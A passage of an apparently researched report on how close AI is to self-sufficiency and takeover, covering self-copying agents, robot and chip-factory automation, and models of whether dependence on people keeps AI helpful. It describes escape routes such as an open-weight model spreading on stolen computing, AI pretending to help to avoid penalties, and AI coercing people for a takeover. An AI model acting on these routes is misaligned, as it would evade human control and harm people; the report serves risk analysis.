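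The costs should fall. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given score on AI benchmarks has been falling about 13-fold a year. Most of the saving comes from smaller, more efficient models that do the same work on less hardware, since the rent for a given chip doesn't fall nearly as fast. The table shows what would happen to an agent that now earns $300 a month if its computing bill fell 13-fold a year and its other costs stayed the same.

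| | Now | In one year | In two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing | $1,080 | $83 | $6 |
| Other costs | $120 | $120 | $120 |
| Income needed | $1,200 | $203 | $126 |
| Profit if income stays at $300 | −$900 | $97 | $174 |
| Profit if income also falls 13-fold a year | −$900 | −$180 | −$125 |

If the agent's income doesn't fall, it goes from a heavy loss to a profit within a year. Even samiopenlife would cover its costs after about 18 months if its whole bill fell this fast. At a profit of $97 a month, the agent in the table could save enough in a little over two months to pay for a second agent's first month, and the lineage could begin to grow.

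But there is little reason to expect its income to hold up, because everyone else's computing gets cheaper too. A customer who pays $300 for an agent's articles today could have the same model write them a year later for a few dollars, so the agent would have to cut its prices or lose the work. Human businesses also face cheaper competition, but it doesn't usually come from copies of themselves. In the last row of the table, the agent never breaks even because its income starts below its computing bill and falls just as fast. Cheaper computing therefore helps only an agent that has something its customers can't easily get from their own AI, such as a reputation, useful private data or a good idea.

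A self-copying AI that took over two million devices could steal computing power equal to 40 H100s. It wouldn't have to pay for that power, or please anyone to earn the money, as the shopkeeper does. Renting the same amount would cost $72,000 to $115,000 a month at the prices above, so each device would contribute only about 4 to 6 cents' worth a month.

### The missing links

| Ability | Evidence so far |
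|---|---|
| Renting a server | Shown |
| Installing a model on a machine the agent can already use | Shown, including on unfamiliar hardware |
| Taking a model's weights from its developer | Only past simple security |
| Breaking into a machine and copying its own weights there | Only on weak targets that researchers had prepared |
| Making copies that make further copies | Only on a short series of such targets |
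| Spreading across household devices | Only on imitation devices with no login, with the directing model elsewhere |
| Finding suitable machines on the open internet | Not shown |
| Keeping copies running for months without help | Not shown |
| Running a small business at a profit | Only with people doing the physical work and paying for the model |
| Earning more than all its own costs | Not shown |

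An agent wouldn't need every ability in the table. It could do without the last two if it stole its computing, and it wouldn't have to break into servers if it earned enough to rent them. An open-weight model doesn't need to escape from its developer, because anyone can already download it. The shortest route to a self-copying AI that lasts is therefore an open-weight model running on stolen computing. That route still lacks a model that can find enough vulnerable machines by itself and run well on them. An AI that pays for itself looks further off, and cheaper computing alone won't make it possible.

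## How close AI is to running its own factories and power supply

An AI running on stolen or rented computers still depends on people to generate the electricity and to build and repair the machines. A self-sufficient AI population would have to do all of this itself. No AI can do so today, and forecasts differ by decades on when one could.

If everyone died, robots would first have to take over the power stations and the grid, within days or weeks, and then keep repairing whatever failed, from transformers to the cooling pumps in data centres. The chips would last for years, but to replace them, robots would have to run every step from the quartz mine to the chip factory, and make spare parts for the lithography machines that etch the chips. They would also have to replace worn-out robots, which means making motors, gears and batteries. Cotra adds on Planned Obsolescence that the AIs would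 have to find substitutes for scarce materials and might have to cope with heat and pollution from their own industry. Cotra expects all this to take science far beyond what people know now.

These industries are also hard to separate from the rest of the economy, as the interviewer Clara Collier pointed out when Cotra and Lee debated the subject in Asterisk in 2026. A chip factory, for example, buys pumps, filters and solvents from firms that have no particular reason to automate for AI's sake.

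### Two forecasts

Cotra thinks a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years, and more likely than not will exist within ten. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he puts the chance that it never happens at 10 or 20%.

Cotra's date depends on AI speeding up AI research, rather than on extrapolating the progress of today's robots. In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra expects AI to become just able to do AI research without people in the next couple of years, and to matter more to that research than people do a couple of years later. Within another year, progress would be so fast that people would only get in the way. The resulting systems might learn new skills from far less data, including how to operate robots and run chip factories. These steps would take about five of the ten years. Most of the remaining time would be spent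 building enough robots and putting the AI to work.

Lee's first examples are machines that worked but spread more slowly than expected. In about 2020 he visited Starship, whose small wheeled robots deliver lunch at four miles an hour, and wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. The company has grown a lot since then, but its robots still aren't everywhere. Waymo's self-driving software handled 99% of cases correctly about ten years ago, but the remaining 1% took much longer than people expected. The roboticist Rodney Brooks similarly argues that pleasing a few dozen early customers is far easier than expanding to serve everyone.

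These are good reasons to distrust a smooth forecast, but the comparison is slightly unfair. A chip company can automate its own factory without the kind of permission a driverless taxi needs to carry the public. More importantly, people did nearly all the engineering on those projects. If Cotra is right about AI research, engineers will have much more help from AI in developing the next robots. If not, the ten-year forecast loses most of its support, even if robots keep improving at their present rate.

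### Brains or bodies

Tens of thousands of humanoid robots already exist, but most aren't very useful. Cotra thinks the main reason is poor software. If so, better software could suddenly make existing robots useful. Lee thinks their bodies are also inadequate, especially their hands. A human hand has many touch sensors and can pick something up without crushing it, which is much harder for a robot than dancing. Collier mentions Brooks's argument that engineers don't yet have sensors that could record what a skilled hand feels, so they lack the data to train a robot in the same skills. Others reply that different sensors could compensate, as radar and lidar do for the limits of a self-driving car's cameras.

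Some recent evidence favours Cotra. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report for Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) note that the company Physical Intelligence has done high-precision tasks with only simple grippers. In November 2026 the Chinese manufacturer AGIBOT put six humanoids to work in a Shanghai convenience store for 24 hours. Neely (2026), in *Automation exception logs (robotics)*, reports that four finished the shift. Another walked out of the store after it couldn't get around a full rubbish bin, which looks more like a failure of judgement than a problem with its legs. The sixth couldn't stock shelves, possibly because of its hands.

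Robots are also beginning to practise with less human help. In *Import AI 463*, Clark (2026) describes ENPIRE, Nvidia software that lets real robots run experiments and improve from the results, though Clark calls this process crude.

Cotra asked whether someone could build a great robotic hand for $100 million, or whether nobody knows how. Investors may soon find out. AGIBOT spun off its robot-hand business in January, and Leikeji reports that the new company closed three funding rounds in six months and was valued at $1 billion. If hands are still poor after several years of such investment, lack of money will be a less convincing explanation. Robots might also manage with poor hands. Lee grants that cheap, reliable ones could do most jobs if people redesigned machines to have, say, bigger knobs.

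### Wear and repair

Lee worries about a robot that goes back to the factory every week because a motor in its elbow has worn down, whereas people can work for decades and their cut fingers heal. Most humanoid robots also run for only two to four hours on a charge, according to McKinsey's *Humanoid robots*, while shifts last eight to twelve. Swappable batteries would help with that, but they wouldn't keep motors from wearing down.

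The published trials are encouraging but limited. Interesting Engineering's *The Humanoid Robot Reality Check* (2026) describes a humanoid from the company Figure that spent eleven months at a BMW plant in South Carolina. By Figure's own count, it moved more than 90,000 metal parts in about 1,250 hours, or one every 50 seconds. Those hours equal about 125 ten-hour shifts, roughly half the working days in eleven months.

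AGIBOT (2026) reports that several of its robots performed 64,828 tasks over 64 hours on a tablet production line, with a 99.99% success rate. That is about six failures, or one every ten hours. This would be an excellent record in a factory with people nearby to fix them. But at that rate, 100,000 such lines would have nearly 10,000 failures an hour, and if people were gone, robots would have to fix them all. Many failures might be as minor as a dropped tablet, but some would stop the line.

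### How many robots, and how soon

Suppose factories make 10,000 humanoids a year and output doubles every year. Annual output reaches 100 million when

10,000 × 2^n = 100,000,000,

which gives n = log₂(10,000) ≈ 13.3 years. If doubling takes two years, it takes 26.6 years, and if it takes six months, only 6.6.

A robot that soon breaks adds little to the number at work. The table shows how long it would take to have 100 million robots working at once if production starts at the same 10,000 a year.

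| Working life | Output doubles every 6 months | Every year | Every 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 6.9 years | 12.8 years | 23.6 years |
| 1 year | 7.1 years | 13.8 years | 27.1 years |
| 1 month | 8.5 years | 16.9 years | 33.8 years |
| 1 week | 9.5 years | 19.0 years | 38.0 years |

The doubling time matters much more than the robots' working life. With yearly doubling, robots that last one year instead of ten delay the result by only a year. But the bottom row is misleading because it would require making 5.2 billion robots a year, and nobody would keep buying machines that broke after a week.

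Such robots also couldn't keep themselves going without people. According to Denain and Rivière, Agility plans to employ 500 people at its RoboFab factory and make 10,000 humanoids a year, although they think 6,000 is more realistic. At 6,000 a year, if each person works 2,000 hours, each robot takes about 167 hours of work. A robot working at human speed day and night would therefore need about a week to assemble one successor, with no time left that week to make the parts, mine the metal or maintain the power supply. A self-sufficient population needs robots that do considerably more work in their lives than it takes to replace them.

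Actual output has already passed the starting point in this example. Denain and Rivière estimate that companies made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025 and that output had been doubling every six months. Shipment counts for the first half of 2026 differ by about a factor of two. TechNode's *Chinese makers accounted for more than 97% of global humanoid robot shipments* (2026) gives about 19,100. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300% YoY in H1 2026* (2026) gives more than 22,000, and Koetsier's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (2026) gives nearly 25,000. Tao and Zhang's *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (2026) cites an industry report that puts China's shipments alone above 40,000. If output doubles every year, a twofold difference moves the date by only one year.

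TechNode reports a projected output of 60,000 humanoid robots in 2026. If output then doubled every year, it would reach 100 million a year in about 2037. IDC's *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026) forecasts growth of nearly 95% a year, close to doubling, and more than 510,000 humanoids a year by 2030.

The growth may not last, because few people now buy humanoids for ordinary work. By Counterpoint Research's count, more than 60% went to entertainment, performance, data collection and research, while 13%, or roughly 2,900 robots, went to manufacturing.

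If humanoids could do most manual work, demand would no longer limit production, but parts and factories might. Denain and Rivière think the tightest limit is precision gears called reducers, which let a small motor move a heavy limb. A simple humanoid needs six of one type, and the world makes about 3 million of those a year, enough for 500,000 robots if nobody else bought any. New factories take at least six to nine months to build in China and usually more than two years in the West. If demand jumped at the end of 2027, Denain and Rivière think humanoid output could clearly reach 1.5 to 3 million a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million.

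Five more years at the plausible rate would add 25 to 50 million robots by the end of 2035, even if annual production stopped growing. Cotra thinks an AI population of reasonable size would need millions of bodies, so this could be enough. The calculation leaves out robots building robots, which would speed up production. But it also assumes that robots capable of most manual work will arrive within about a year, and they may arrive later, judging by the robot that walked out of the shop.

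### What only the workers know

Lee imagined everyone in the semiconductor industry disappearing and leaving behind the machines and the textbooks. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of workers know things that nobody has written down, such as which settings keep a particular machine from failing. An AI population that had never done the work would face the same problem.

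Cotra expects companies to train AI on this knowledge first, because AI developers already want more chips than the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC can make. If they don't, an AI that learns well enough could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error. Lee wasn't sure that automation would relieve the shortage, since the obstacle to new factories might be a lack of expertise.

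Chip factories are already highly automated. Industry insiders quoted in TMTPost's *三星电子半导体部门设机器人团队，拟2028年开始实际部署*, a Chinese news item about Samsung, put automation at about 90% in chipmaking (the front end) and 80% in packaging and testing (the back end). People still replace worn parts and maintain the equipment. SEMI, the chip industry's trade association, calls this reliance on manual maintenance a key constraint on fully autonomous factories.

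Companies are now trying to remove it. Samsung has set up a robotics team whose first target will probably be preventive maintenance, according to Wang (2026) in *Samsung builds fab robot team, targets chip equipment maintenance*. TMTPost says Samsung plans to test the technology next year and start using robots in 2028. Cleanroom Technology's *SK Hynix to build AI‑driven autonomous fab by 2030* describes a similar goal at a rival. Chen (2026), in *Samsung, SK Hynix, Micron forge rare alliance*, says the two companies and the American chipmaker Micron are reportedly working on shared charging standards for factory robots.

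Lee was right that the remaining work is mostly fixing machines, and Cotra was right that companies would try to automate it. Maintenance is also where unwritten knowledge matters most, so Samsung's robots will be a good test of Lee's objection. Even if they succeed, AI will still be far from running its own factories. The most advanced lithography machines all come from one Dutch company, ASML, which has thousands of suppliers, and a chip factory without workers would stop if those suppliers stopped working.

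### The last 1% of each job

Lee expects specialised robots to do most physical work, because a robot bolted to the floor is cheaper and easier to repair than one that walks, and a person can bring it parts. Companies would automate 95 to 99% of each job, hire people for the rest, and expand the whole system.

Stopping short of full automation makes economic sense. A factory that automates 99% of the work of 1,000 people needs only ten of them. Replacing those ten would save 1% of the original wage bill, and it might require a robot that can crawl under a machine and work out why it is leaking. The owner would probably keep the ten people and build another factory.

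Euronews' *Five million robots now work in factories as humanoid hype is tested* (2026) reports more than five million industrial robots at work, compared with a few thousand humanoids shipped to factories in the first half of the year. Humanoids are useful where specialised machines don't fit. Tom's Hardware's *STMicro to deploy humanoid robots to its legacy fabs in Europe* reports that the chipmaker STMicroelectronics plans to put more than 100 in its factories. Engineers designed some of these factories decades ago, before specialised equipment took over wafer handling.

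Cotra expects general-purpose robots to learn the remaining tasks by training on a very broad range of examples, much as language models learned to write code, essays and conversation at about the same time. No one would then have to design a separate machine for each odd job. An AI population that wanted to do without people could also automate the last 1% even at a loss, if it had the robots and enough time before it lost human help.

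### Machines more like living things

Lee suggested that steel and plastic might never match the human body at some tasks, just as aeroplanes outfly birds but can't land on a branch. Cotra took this as a reason to expect self-sustaining AI sooner, because a superintelligent AI in a data centre might direct people and robots in a laboratory to develop tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. On Planned Obsolescence, Cotra imagines AIs eventually running inside bacteria-like machines that would reproduce within hours using common elements such as carbon and oxygen.

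Manufacturing would hardly be a constraint for an AI that had microscopic self-copying machines. One gram of machines that doubled every day would become more than a million tonnes in 40 days, given enough material and energy. The obstacle is inventing them. Lee thinks a sufficiently intelligent AI would probably find a way, but that it could take decades. Bacteria prove that such machines are possible, but not that anyone can make them build computers or run an AI. This route deserves some weight because nobody can rule it out, but robot shipments and factory plans don't help estimate when it might work.

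### How many people AI still needs

Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people are needed to keep today's AI running, and would like someone to estimate the number carefully and track it as it falls. That number could fall a lot without reaching zero. Lee thinks that, if people accepted the arrangement, AI could run a whole society by directing people who wear cameras and earpieces, a decade or more before robots could do everything at a reasonable cost.

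Cotra asked whether millions of robots might eventually need only thousands of people. Lee doubts it because the odd jobs that still need people are spread out. A mine in Chile that needs a person needs one in Chile. Keeping one post staffed around the clock takes more than four people working 40-hour weeks, so 5,000 people could cover only about 1,200 posts. An AI population could manage with fewer people if it used a few sites close together, or if most sites needed only an occasional visit.

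The number of people AI needs to keep its factories and power supply running matters because an AI planning a takeover would find it very hard to coerce or recruit tens of millions of people. A few thousand would be much easier, and some might volunteer. Takeover could therefore become much more practical while AI was still some way from self-sufficiency. If the number were 20 million now and halved every year, it would reach 5,000 in about 12 years.

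### What would change their minds

Cotra would expect a later date if general-purpose robotics stagnated over the next two or three years, or if machines of some kind didn't take over more of the work of producing AI. Lee is watching humanoids in particular, including their cost and ease of repair. A rapid rise in their numbers would suggest he was wrong, even if they weren't very good. If robotics advanced quickly but companies made few humanoids, he would take it as a sign that people would remain essential, whereas Cotra would still count the progress of specialised machines.

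Humanoid robot shipments nearly quadrupled in a year by TechNode's count, so the shipment numbers alone increasingly suggest Lee is wrong. But a robot used for trade-show performances doesn't replace a maintenance engineer. Better evidence would be humanoids doing a growing share of factory jobs and lasting for years in them, which shipment figures don't measure.

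## Whether needing people would keep AI helpful to them

Cotra guesses that today's AI needs tens of millions of people to keep it running. Samuel Butler thought such dependence would lead machines to treat people well. In an 1863 letter to The Press, he reasoned that people mostly treat horses and dogs well, and that machines would need people just as much, to feed them, repair them and build their offspring. If humanity died out, he wrote, the machines would be at least as badly off as people would be in a Britain with no animals and no foreign trade. But he added that the dependence would last only until machines developed "reproductive organs" of their own, and that people had every reason to help them do so.

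Farm animals are a worrying comparison. A farmer who needs eggs has a reason to keep hens alive and laying, but not to let them outdoors, and keeping them in cages has often been the cheapest way to produce eggs. The farmer also has no need to keep more hens than it takes to supply the eggs. Similarly, an AI population that depended on electricians would have a reason to look after the electricians, but not their retired parents.

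James Lovelock, the scientist behind the Gaia hypothesis (that living things help to keep the Earth habitable), proposed a different reason for machines to protect life. In his 2019 book *Novacene*, he argued that electronic life would need a cool planet too, because above roughly 50 °C an Earth covered in oceans would become too corrosive even for machines. They would therefore want to keep the plants and algae that help to cool it. This is a fair answer to the claim that machines and living things need completely different surroundings. But it gives machines no reason to keep people, and they might find it easier to cool the Earth with mirrors in space than with plants and algae. Computers also run well in the cold, so a planet that suited them could still be too cold for crops.

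### Partners in one organism

A more ambitious hope is that people and AI could become so dependent on each other that neither could gain by harming the other. About two billion years ago, one microbe began living inside another, and the pair became the complex cell from which all animals and plants descend. The biologists Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg ask whether people and AI could similarly become a single "evolutionary individual". According to the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025), they imagine people providing reproduction and energy while AI handles information. They see early signs of this in AI's influence on whom people marry and which jobs they get, and in people's growing reliance on it for memory and decisions.

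AI's need for people would protect them if humans and AI could reproduce only together. *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (Rainey, 2023) suggests a simple arrangement in which every child receives an AI copied from the ones its parents used. An AI that helped its family thrive would spread as the family had more children, and one that harmed its family would die out.

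The arrangement has two weaknesses. It rewards an AI for helping people have children, not for making them happy, so an AI that nagged its owners into having six children might spread widely. It also works only if AI can't spread in any other way, such as by copying itself onto a rented server.

Biology has examples of this kind of escape. Contagious cancers in dogs and Tasmanian devils each began as one animal's cells and now spread from animal to animal as independent lineages (Rainey, 2026, *Autogenic transitions in individuality*). Rainey expects that if AI systems reproduced by themselves, a stable partnership with people would need some way to punish cheats or choose better partners, as partnerships between species often do.

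Even a successful merger might not leave people in charge. When two ancient microbes merged, one gave rise to the nucleus, which controls the cell, and the other became the mitochondrion, which supplies energy and has lost most of its genes. Rainey warns that people could end up like mitochondria, essential but subordinate, and that having created AI would not protect them. This could begin in ordinary companies if a firm stored its routines and decisions in an AI. The firm could copy that AI to start new branches, and each branch would hire and keep the people who went along with the AI. Hochberg points out that many such transitions involved a loss of autonomy but produced more stable forms of life, though that may be little comfort to the people who lose their autonomy.

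### Helping people as insurance

Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, turn Butler's conjecture into a mathematical model. They find that dependence on people isn't enough by itself to keep AI helpful. Suppose helpful AI makes people richer, and people spend the money on more power stations. Selfish AI can use the electricity too, without spending any resources on helping, so it still multiplies faster. Natural selection favours helping only if people give helpful systems something they withhold from the others.

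Lo and Zhao mainly suggest that AI systems would need people to rescue them after a disaster. All the systems in a lineage share weights, software and data centres, so a single fault, power shortage or shutdown can stop them all. If people restore the helpful systems first, helping people takes a little effort in normal times but gets a system restored sooner after a failure.

In the model, each copy in a lineage is either aligned or self-directed in each generation, which lasts from a few months to a year. An aligned copy uses part of its resources to provide a service for people, while a self-directed copy uses all of them to make more copies. The lineage passes on a fixed share of aligned behaviour, f, and selection favours the share that makes the lineage grow fastest in the long run.

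Long-run growth depends on multiplying, not adding. A population that doubles and then loses 90% of its members is left with a fifth of its original size, even though its average growth factor over the two periods, 1.05, looks like a small gain. The quantity that matters is therefore the average logarithm of growth:

p log[f a₁ + (1 − f) b₁] + (1 − p) log[f a₂ + (1 − f) b₂]

Here p is the chance of a failure, a is the growth of aligned copies and b that of self-directed ones, with 1 for a failure and 2 for a normal period. If aligned copies do better in failures and self-directed copies do better otherwise, the best share is

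f* = p b₂/(b₂ − a₂) − (1 − p) b₁/(a₁ − b₁),

or zero if this is negative, and 1 if it is above 1. The first term is larger when failures are common and helping is cheap. The second is larger when self-directed copies survive failures well anyway.

For example, using invented numbers, suppose helpful systems grow 1.2-fold in a normal period and 0.8-fold in a failure, while self-directed ones grow 1.5-fold and 0.1-fold. Failures happen in one period out of five. Then

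f* = 0.2 × 1.5/0.3 − 0.8 × 0.1/0.7 ≈ 0.89,

so the fastest-growing lineage is helpful 89% of the time. The table shows how much a lineage grows over four normal periods and one failure. The last column supposes that self-directed systems have become better at surviving failures, and keep 60% of their number instead of 10%.

| Share of helpful behaviour | Growth over five periods | Growth if self-directed systems keep 60% in a failure |
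|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.51 times | 3.04 times |
| 50% | 1.49 times | 2.33 times |
| 89% | 1.67 times | 1.80 times |
| 100% | 1.66 times | 1.66 times |

At first, a wholly self-directed lineage halves every five periods, even though its simple average growth (1.22-fold) is higher than that of a wholly helpful lineage (1.12-fold). The wholly helpful lineage does almost as well as the best mixture, so selection would be slow to remove the last of its good behaviour.

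The last column reverses the result. The formula gives −1.4, so the best share is zero, and a lineage grows faster the less it helps. In this example, helping no longer speeds a lineage's growth once self-directed systems can keep about 44% of their number in a failure. In Lo and Zhao's full model, self-repair also benefits aligned copies, so it would take more self-repair to have the same effect.

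### How accurate people must be, and how independent AI can become

People won't always restore the right systems. Lo and Zhao assume that they restore an aligned copy with probability s and a self-directed copy with probability 1 − s. At s = 0.5 they are choosing at random, and selection never favours helping. Let c be the fraction of its resources that a copy gives up by helping, and let h be the AI's ability to restore itself divided by people's ability to restore it. If people offer nothing except restoration, selection favours some helpful behaviour only when s is above

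s_min = [(1 − p) c (1 + h) + p] / [(1 − p) c + 2p].

Equivalently, for a given accuracy, h must be below

h_max = (2s − 1) p / [(1 − p) c] − (1 − s).

The table applies their formulas to a case in which failures strike 2% of generations and helping costs 10% of a copy's resources.

| People's accuracy | Helpful share if AI can't restore itself | If it restores itself 10% as well as people do | If 20% as well |
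|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20% | 10% | 0.4% |
| 95% | 15% | 4% | 0% |
| 90% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| 85% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Even when accuracy is perfect and AI depends completely on people, the best lineage helps only a fifth of the time. With perfect accuracy, helping no longer has a net benefit for AI once it can restore itself about 20% as well as people can. An AI could therefore lose its reason to help long before it was self-sufficient.

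These results are discouraging partly because failures are rare. Failures in the model are much worse than ordinary outages, because every copy is lost unless someone restores it. A company whose data centre burns down can usually load the same weights somewhere else the next day. Lo and Zhao have no record of disasters like those in their model from which to estimate p. If such disasters are very rare, insurance would matter only if people chose almost perfectly.

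Rewards in normal times are more promising. Suppose each system that people choose to reward receives extra resources equal to a fraction B of a self-directed copy's normal output. Selection then favours complete alignment if

(2s − 1) B ≥ c.

With 95% accuracy and a 10% cost, a reward of about 11% would be enough, however rare failures were. This is also closer to how AI survives now, since companies mostly keep running the models that customers pay for. But customers sometimes pay for things that are bad for them, such as cigarettes, so the accuracy of the reward would still matter a great deal.

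### How the incentive could disappear

AI lineages could insure themselves by spending spare resources on backup power and repair robots instead of on helping people. In the model, selection switches from favoring help to favoring self-repair as soon as self-repair gives more protection for the same resources. Suppose each unit spent on helping people leads them to provide nine extra units of restoration. If a unit spent on self-repair comes to provide ten, the best amount of helping for the lineage drops straight to zero, without a long decline that could serve as a warning.

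A growing AI population could have a similar effect without any new technology. If a fixed number of engineers have to restore twice as many systems, each system gets half as much help on average, and its own ability to recover matters relatively more. This applies to repairs that people have to make one machine at a time, but not to software patches, which can fix a million copies as easily as one.

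People might also stop checking which systems deserve help, because checking takes effort and those who never check still benefit from better-behaved AI. Lo and Zhao model this as competition between two inherited human types, and the careful type dies out if all the benefits are shared. That seems too pessimistic, because people don't have to rely on inherited conscientiousness. Governments, for example, tax everyone and pay inspectors to check restaurant kitchens.

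### Whether some help is enough

Selection could favour some helpful behaviour and still leave too little for people to survive. Lo and Zhao assume that aligned activity increases human population growth, that self-directed activity reduces it, and that both effects strengthen as AI becomes more common relative to people. If its influence can grow without limit, the share of helpful behaviour has to exceed

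harm / (benefit + harm),

where the two quantities are the effects of the same amount of self-directed and aligned activity. If they are equal, AI has to help more than half the time. None of the lineages in the last table comes close.

In this part of the model, if AI can't restore itself at all, its dependence on people protects them from extinction, as Butler hoped. If AI harms people and their numbers fall, fewer remain to rescue it, so the next failures shrink the AI population and people recover. This cycle could repeat and would be miserable to live through, but the human population never falls to zero.

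If AI can restore itself well enough to outgrow the human population without people's help, this protection disappears and the outcome can depend on luck. Lo and Zhao simulated a case in which a larger human population could restore more AI, which made helping people more worthwhile. In one run, five early failures held back the AI population and gave people time to multiply until AI became helpful enough. In another run with the same starting point but only one early failure, AI spread too quickly and the human population dwindled towards zero. AI became helpful enough within ten human generations in 52% of 1,000 runs.

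Lo and Zhao also tried 400,000 combinations of plausible-looking values, all with AI that couldn't restore itself. Selection favoured enough helpful behaviour in only 2.4% of them. When people also gave rewards worth 20% of normal output, the figure rose to 36%. Nobody knows the right ranges for these values, so Lo and Zhao present the figures only as illustrations, not as probabilities that humanity will survive. But the difference between them is further evidence that rewards matter more than rescue.

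The model's result depends heavily on some of its assumptions. It assumes that self-directed AI harms people, when some of it might ignore them. It also lets each copy in a lineage act independently. If all the copies act together, a lineage can't mix the two kinds of behaviour, so selection favours either complete alignment or none. The systems in the model also don't plan ahead. A real AI might notice that people rescue helpful systems, and so behave well only until it can repair itself.

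### What remains when control ends

At present people can do more than reward good behaviour, because they decide which systems to train and run. Lo and Zhao represent this control as a penalty that reduces how many copies a system can make if people judge it self-directed. A heavier penalty isn't always better. In one of their examples, helping reduces the number of copies by 10%, pretending to help by 15%, and escaping human control by 20%, and people misjudge one system in ten. Real help is the most successful strategy only if the penalty is between about 12% and 56%. Below that range, systems do better by being openly self-directed and accepting the penalty. Above it, they do better by pretending, because people sometimes penalise honest systems by mistake but never penalise pretenders.

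Better judgement would therefore help more than harsher punishment. If people misjudged only one system in 20, the paper's formula implies that honest help would win with any penalty above about 11%.

If control ended, only rewards from people would keep AI behaving well. Suppose helping people leaves a system with 5% fewer successors per generation than a self-directed one, and people no longer distinguish between the two. After 50 AI generations, which Lo and Zhao count as about one human generation, the helpful lineage would have shrunk to about 8% of its original size relative to the self-directed one (0.95^50 ≈ 0.08).

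The change can be much slower when people still somewhat favour helpful systems. In three simulated cases, AI took 12 to 45 human generations to get close to its long-run behaviour. In one, it ended up helping a fifth of the time, although it had looked far more helpful just after control ended. A few decades of helpful behaviour would therefore be weak evidence that AI would stay helpful.

People's control over AI could also weaken while they still had it. Lo and Zhao model how far people would keep the skills to manage without AI if those skills were useful only when AI failed. If maintaining the skills reduces human reproduction by 30% and AI fails in 3% of human generations, selection in the model favours keeping them only a tenth of the time. As AI became more reliable, people would be less able to do without it and could put less pressure on it.

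### Losing influence a little at a time

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) applies a similar idea to human institutions. It argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well largely because they need people to function. If AI replaced people as workers, officials, soldiers and artists, these institutions could keep running while responding less and less to what people wanted. This could happen even if no AI sought power and each system did exactly what its owner asked.

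The economy depends on people as workers and customers. Wages make up about 60% of US output, and consumer spending about 70%. Workers can strike and customers can boycott, but they would lose most of that leverage if machines did the work and people had little to spend. Governments depend on people for taxes and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues, like Binder, compare a state that no longer needs its taxpayers to an oil state. Even a dictator needs police officers who will follow orders, and automating the police would remove the risk that they refuse to fire on a crowd.

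Ideologies depend on living people to spread them, so those that ruin their followers usually fade. This crude safeguard could fail if AI systems wrote most of what people read and also passed ideas to one another, because a harmful ideology could then outlast the people it harmed.

These changes could also reinforce one another. Companies that profit from replacing workers could spend some of the money on lobbying against limits on AI. Remedies can also shift the problem elsewhere. If a government taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, people would be better off, but they would depend on the government for money when it no longer depended on them. They would keep that income only if the government still cared about them for some other reason.

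Kulveit and colleagues distinguish between relative and absolute disempowerment. Under relative disempowerment, people are richer than ever but make a shrinking share of the decisions. They compare this to Indigenous cultures in North America, which can now produce and share more art than before but have little influence over the countries around them. Under absolute disempowerment, people can't afford food or land in a booming economy, or live under a government that treats them as a nuisance. Some people might accept relative disempowerment in return for long, comfortable lives, but hardly anyone would accept the absolute kind.

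People might start to lose influence before AI replaces anyone. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests that people will first compete with teams of people and AI. If the most productive teams are those where the human mostly approves the AI's suggestions, their work could drift away from human values even though a person signs off on all of it.

### Whether people would let it happen

Institutions also look after people for reasons other than their usefulness. Pensioners do little paid work, but governments spend heavily on them because they vote. Norway stayed a democracy after it became rich from oil, because its democratic institutions were well established before it found any. These examples suggest that good institutions can outlast the conditions that helped create them. They are weaker evidence about a fully automated state, because people still staff Norway's army and courts and could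 refuse to carry out a coup.

*thoughts on gradual disempowerment* argues that handing some decisions to aligned AI could give people more control over what happens to them, because human leaders are often selfish, closed-minded or incompetent. A patient who follows a good doctor's advice gives up decisions but gains control over their health. This is a good reply to the view that all delegation is a loss, but it depends on whom the AI serves, since a tax agency's AI could be perfectly loyal to the agency without being loyal to taxpayers.

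The same post points out that a gradual problem gives people time to notice and respond, with AI to help them. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, similarly complains that the gradual scenarios include only feedback that makes matters worse. People form movements, pass laws and refuse to use things they dislike. Jedlička expects that fear of advanced AI could cause major conflict before the AI arrives. Billions of people do seem unlikely to lose their jobs and political influence without resisting.

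But people who resist may still lose, because their strength depends on how much others need them. A strike works because the employer can't run the factory without the strikers. People have a good chance of getting what they want if they resist while machines still depend on them, but they may have little left to withhold if they wait until the damage is obvious. The gradual pace therefore helps only if people act on early signs, such as wages making up a falling share of income or officials routinely approving whatever an AI recommends.

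Delegation also has to be hard to undo before it counts as a catastrophe. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) says that people are permanently disempowered only if they lose their influence and have no realistic way of getting it back. A city that lets AI run its traffic lights has lost very little influence if it can change the software next week.

One way to preserve that ability would be to keep AI dependent on people. COAI Research proposes requiring a minimum of human involvement in government, courts, health care and education, even where machines could do the work. Kulveit and colleagues' point about competition applies here, since a country that kept humans in every job would fall behind one that didn't. Reserving only a few decisions for people, such as whether to use force, change the law or keep a data centre connected to the grid, would put a country at much less of a disadvantage.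 But the people who made those decisions would need to understand them well enough to say no, and to be able to enforce their refusal.

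## Whether a mistake could be undone, and how to weigh the risk

People can stop an AI that is spreading only if they find its copies and switch them off faster than it makes new ones. Suppose a population of copies doubles every five days. It grows by a factor of 2^(1/5), or about 1.15, each day, so it shrinks only if defenders remove a daily share r for which

1.15 × (1 − r) < 1,

which means about 13% or more. The table starts with 100,000 copies and assumes that the AI never runs out of machines to copy itself to.

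| Share removed each day | Copies after 60 days | Time until fewer than one copy is left, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 410 million | Never |
| 10% | 740,000 | Never |
| 15% | 24,000 | 16 months |
| 20% | 630 | 4½ months |

Slower copying makes removal much easier. To keep the population from growing, defenders would have to remove half of it every day if it doubled daily, but only a little over 2% a day if it doubled monthly.

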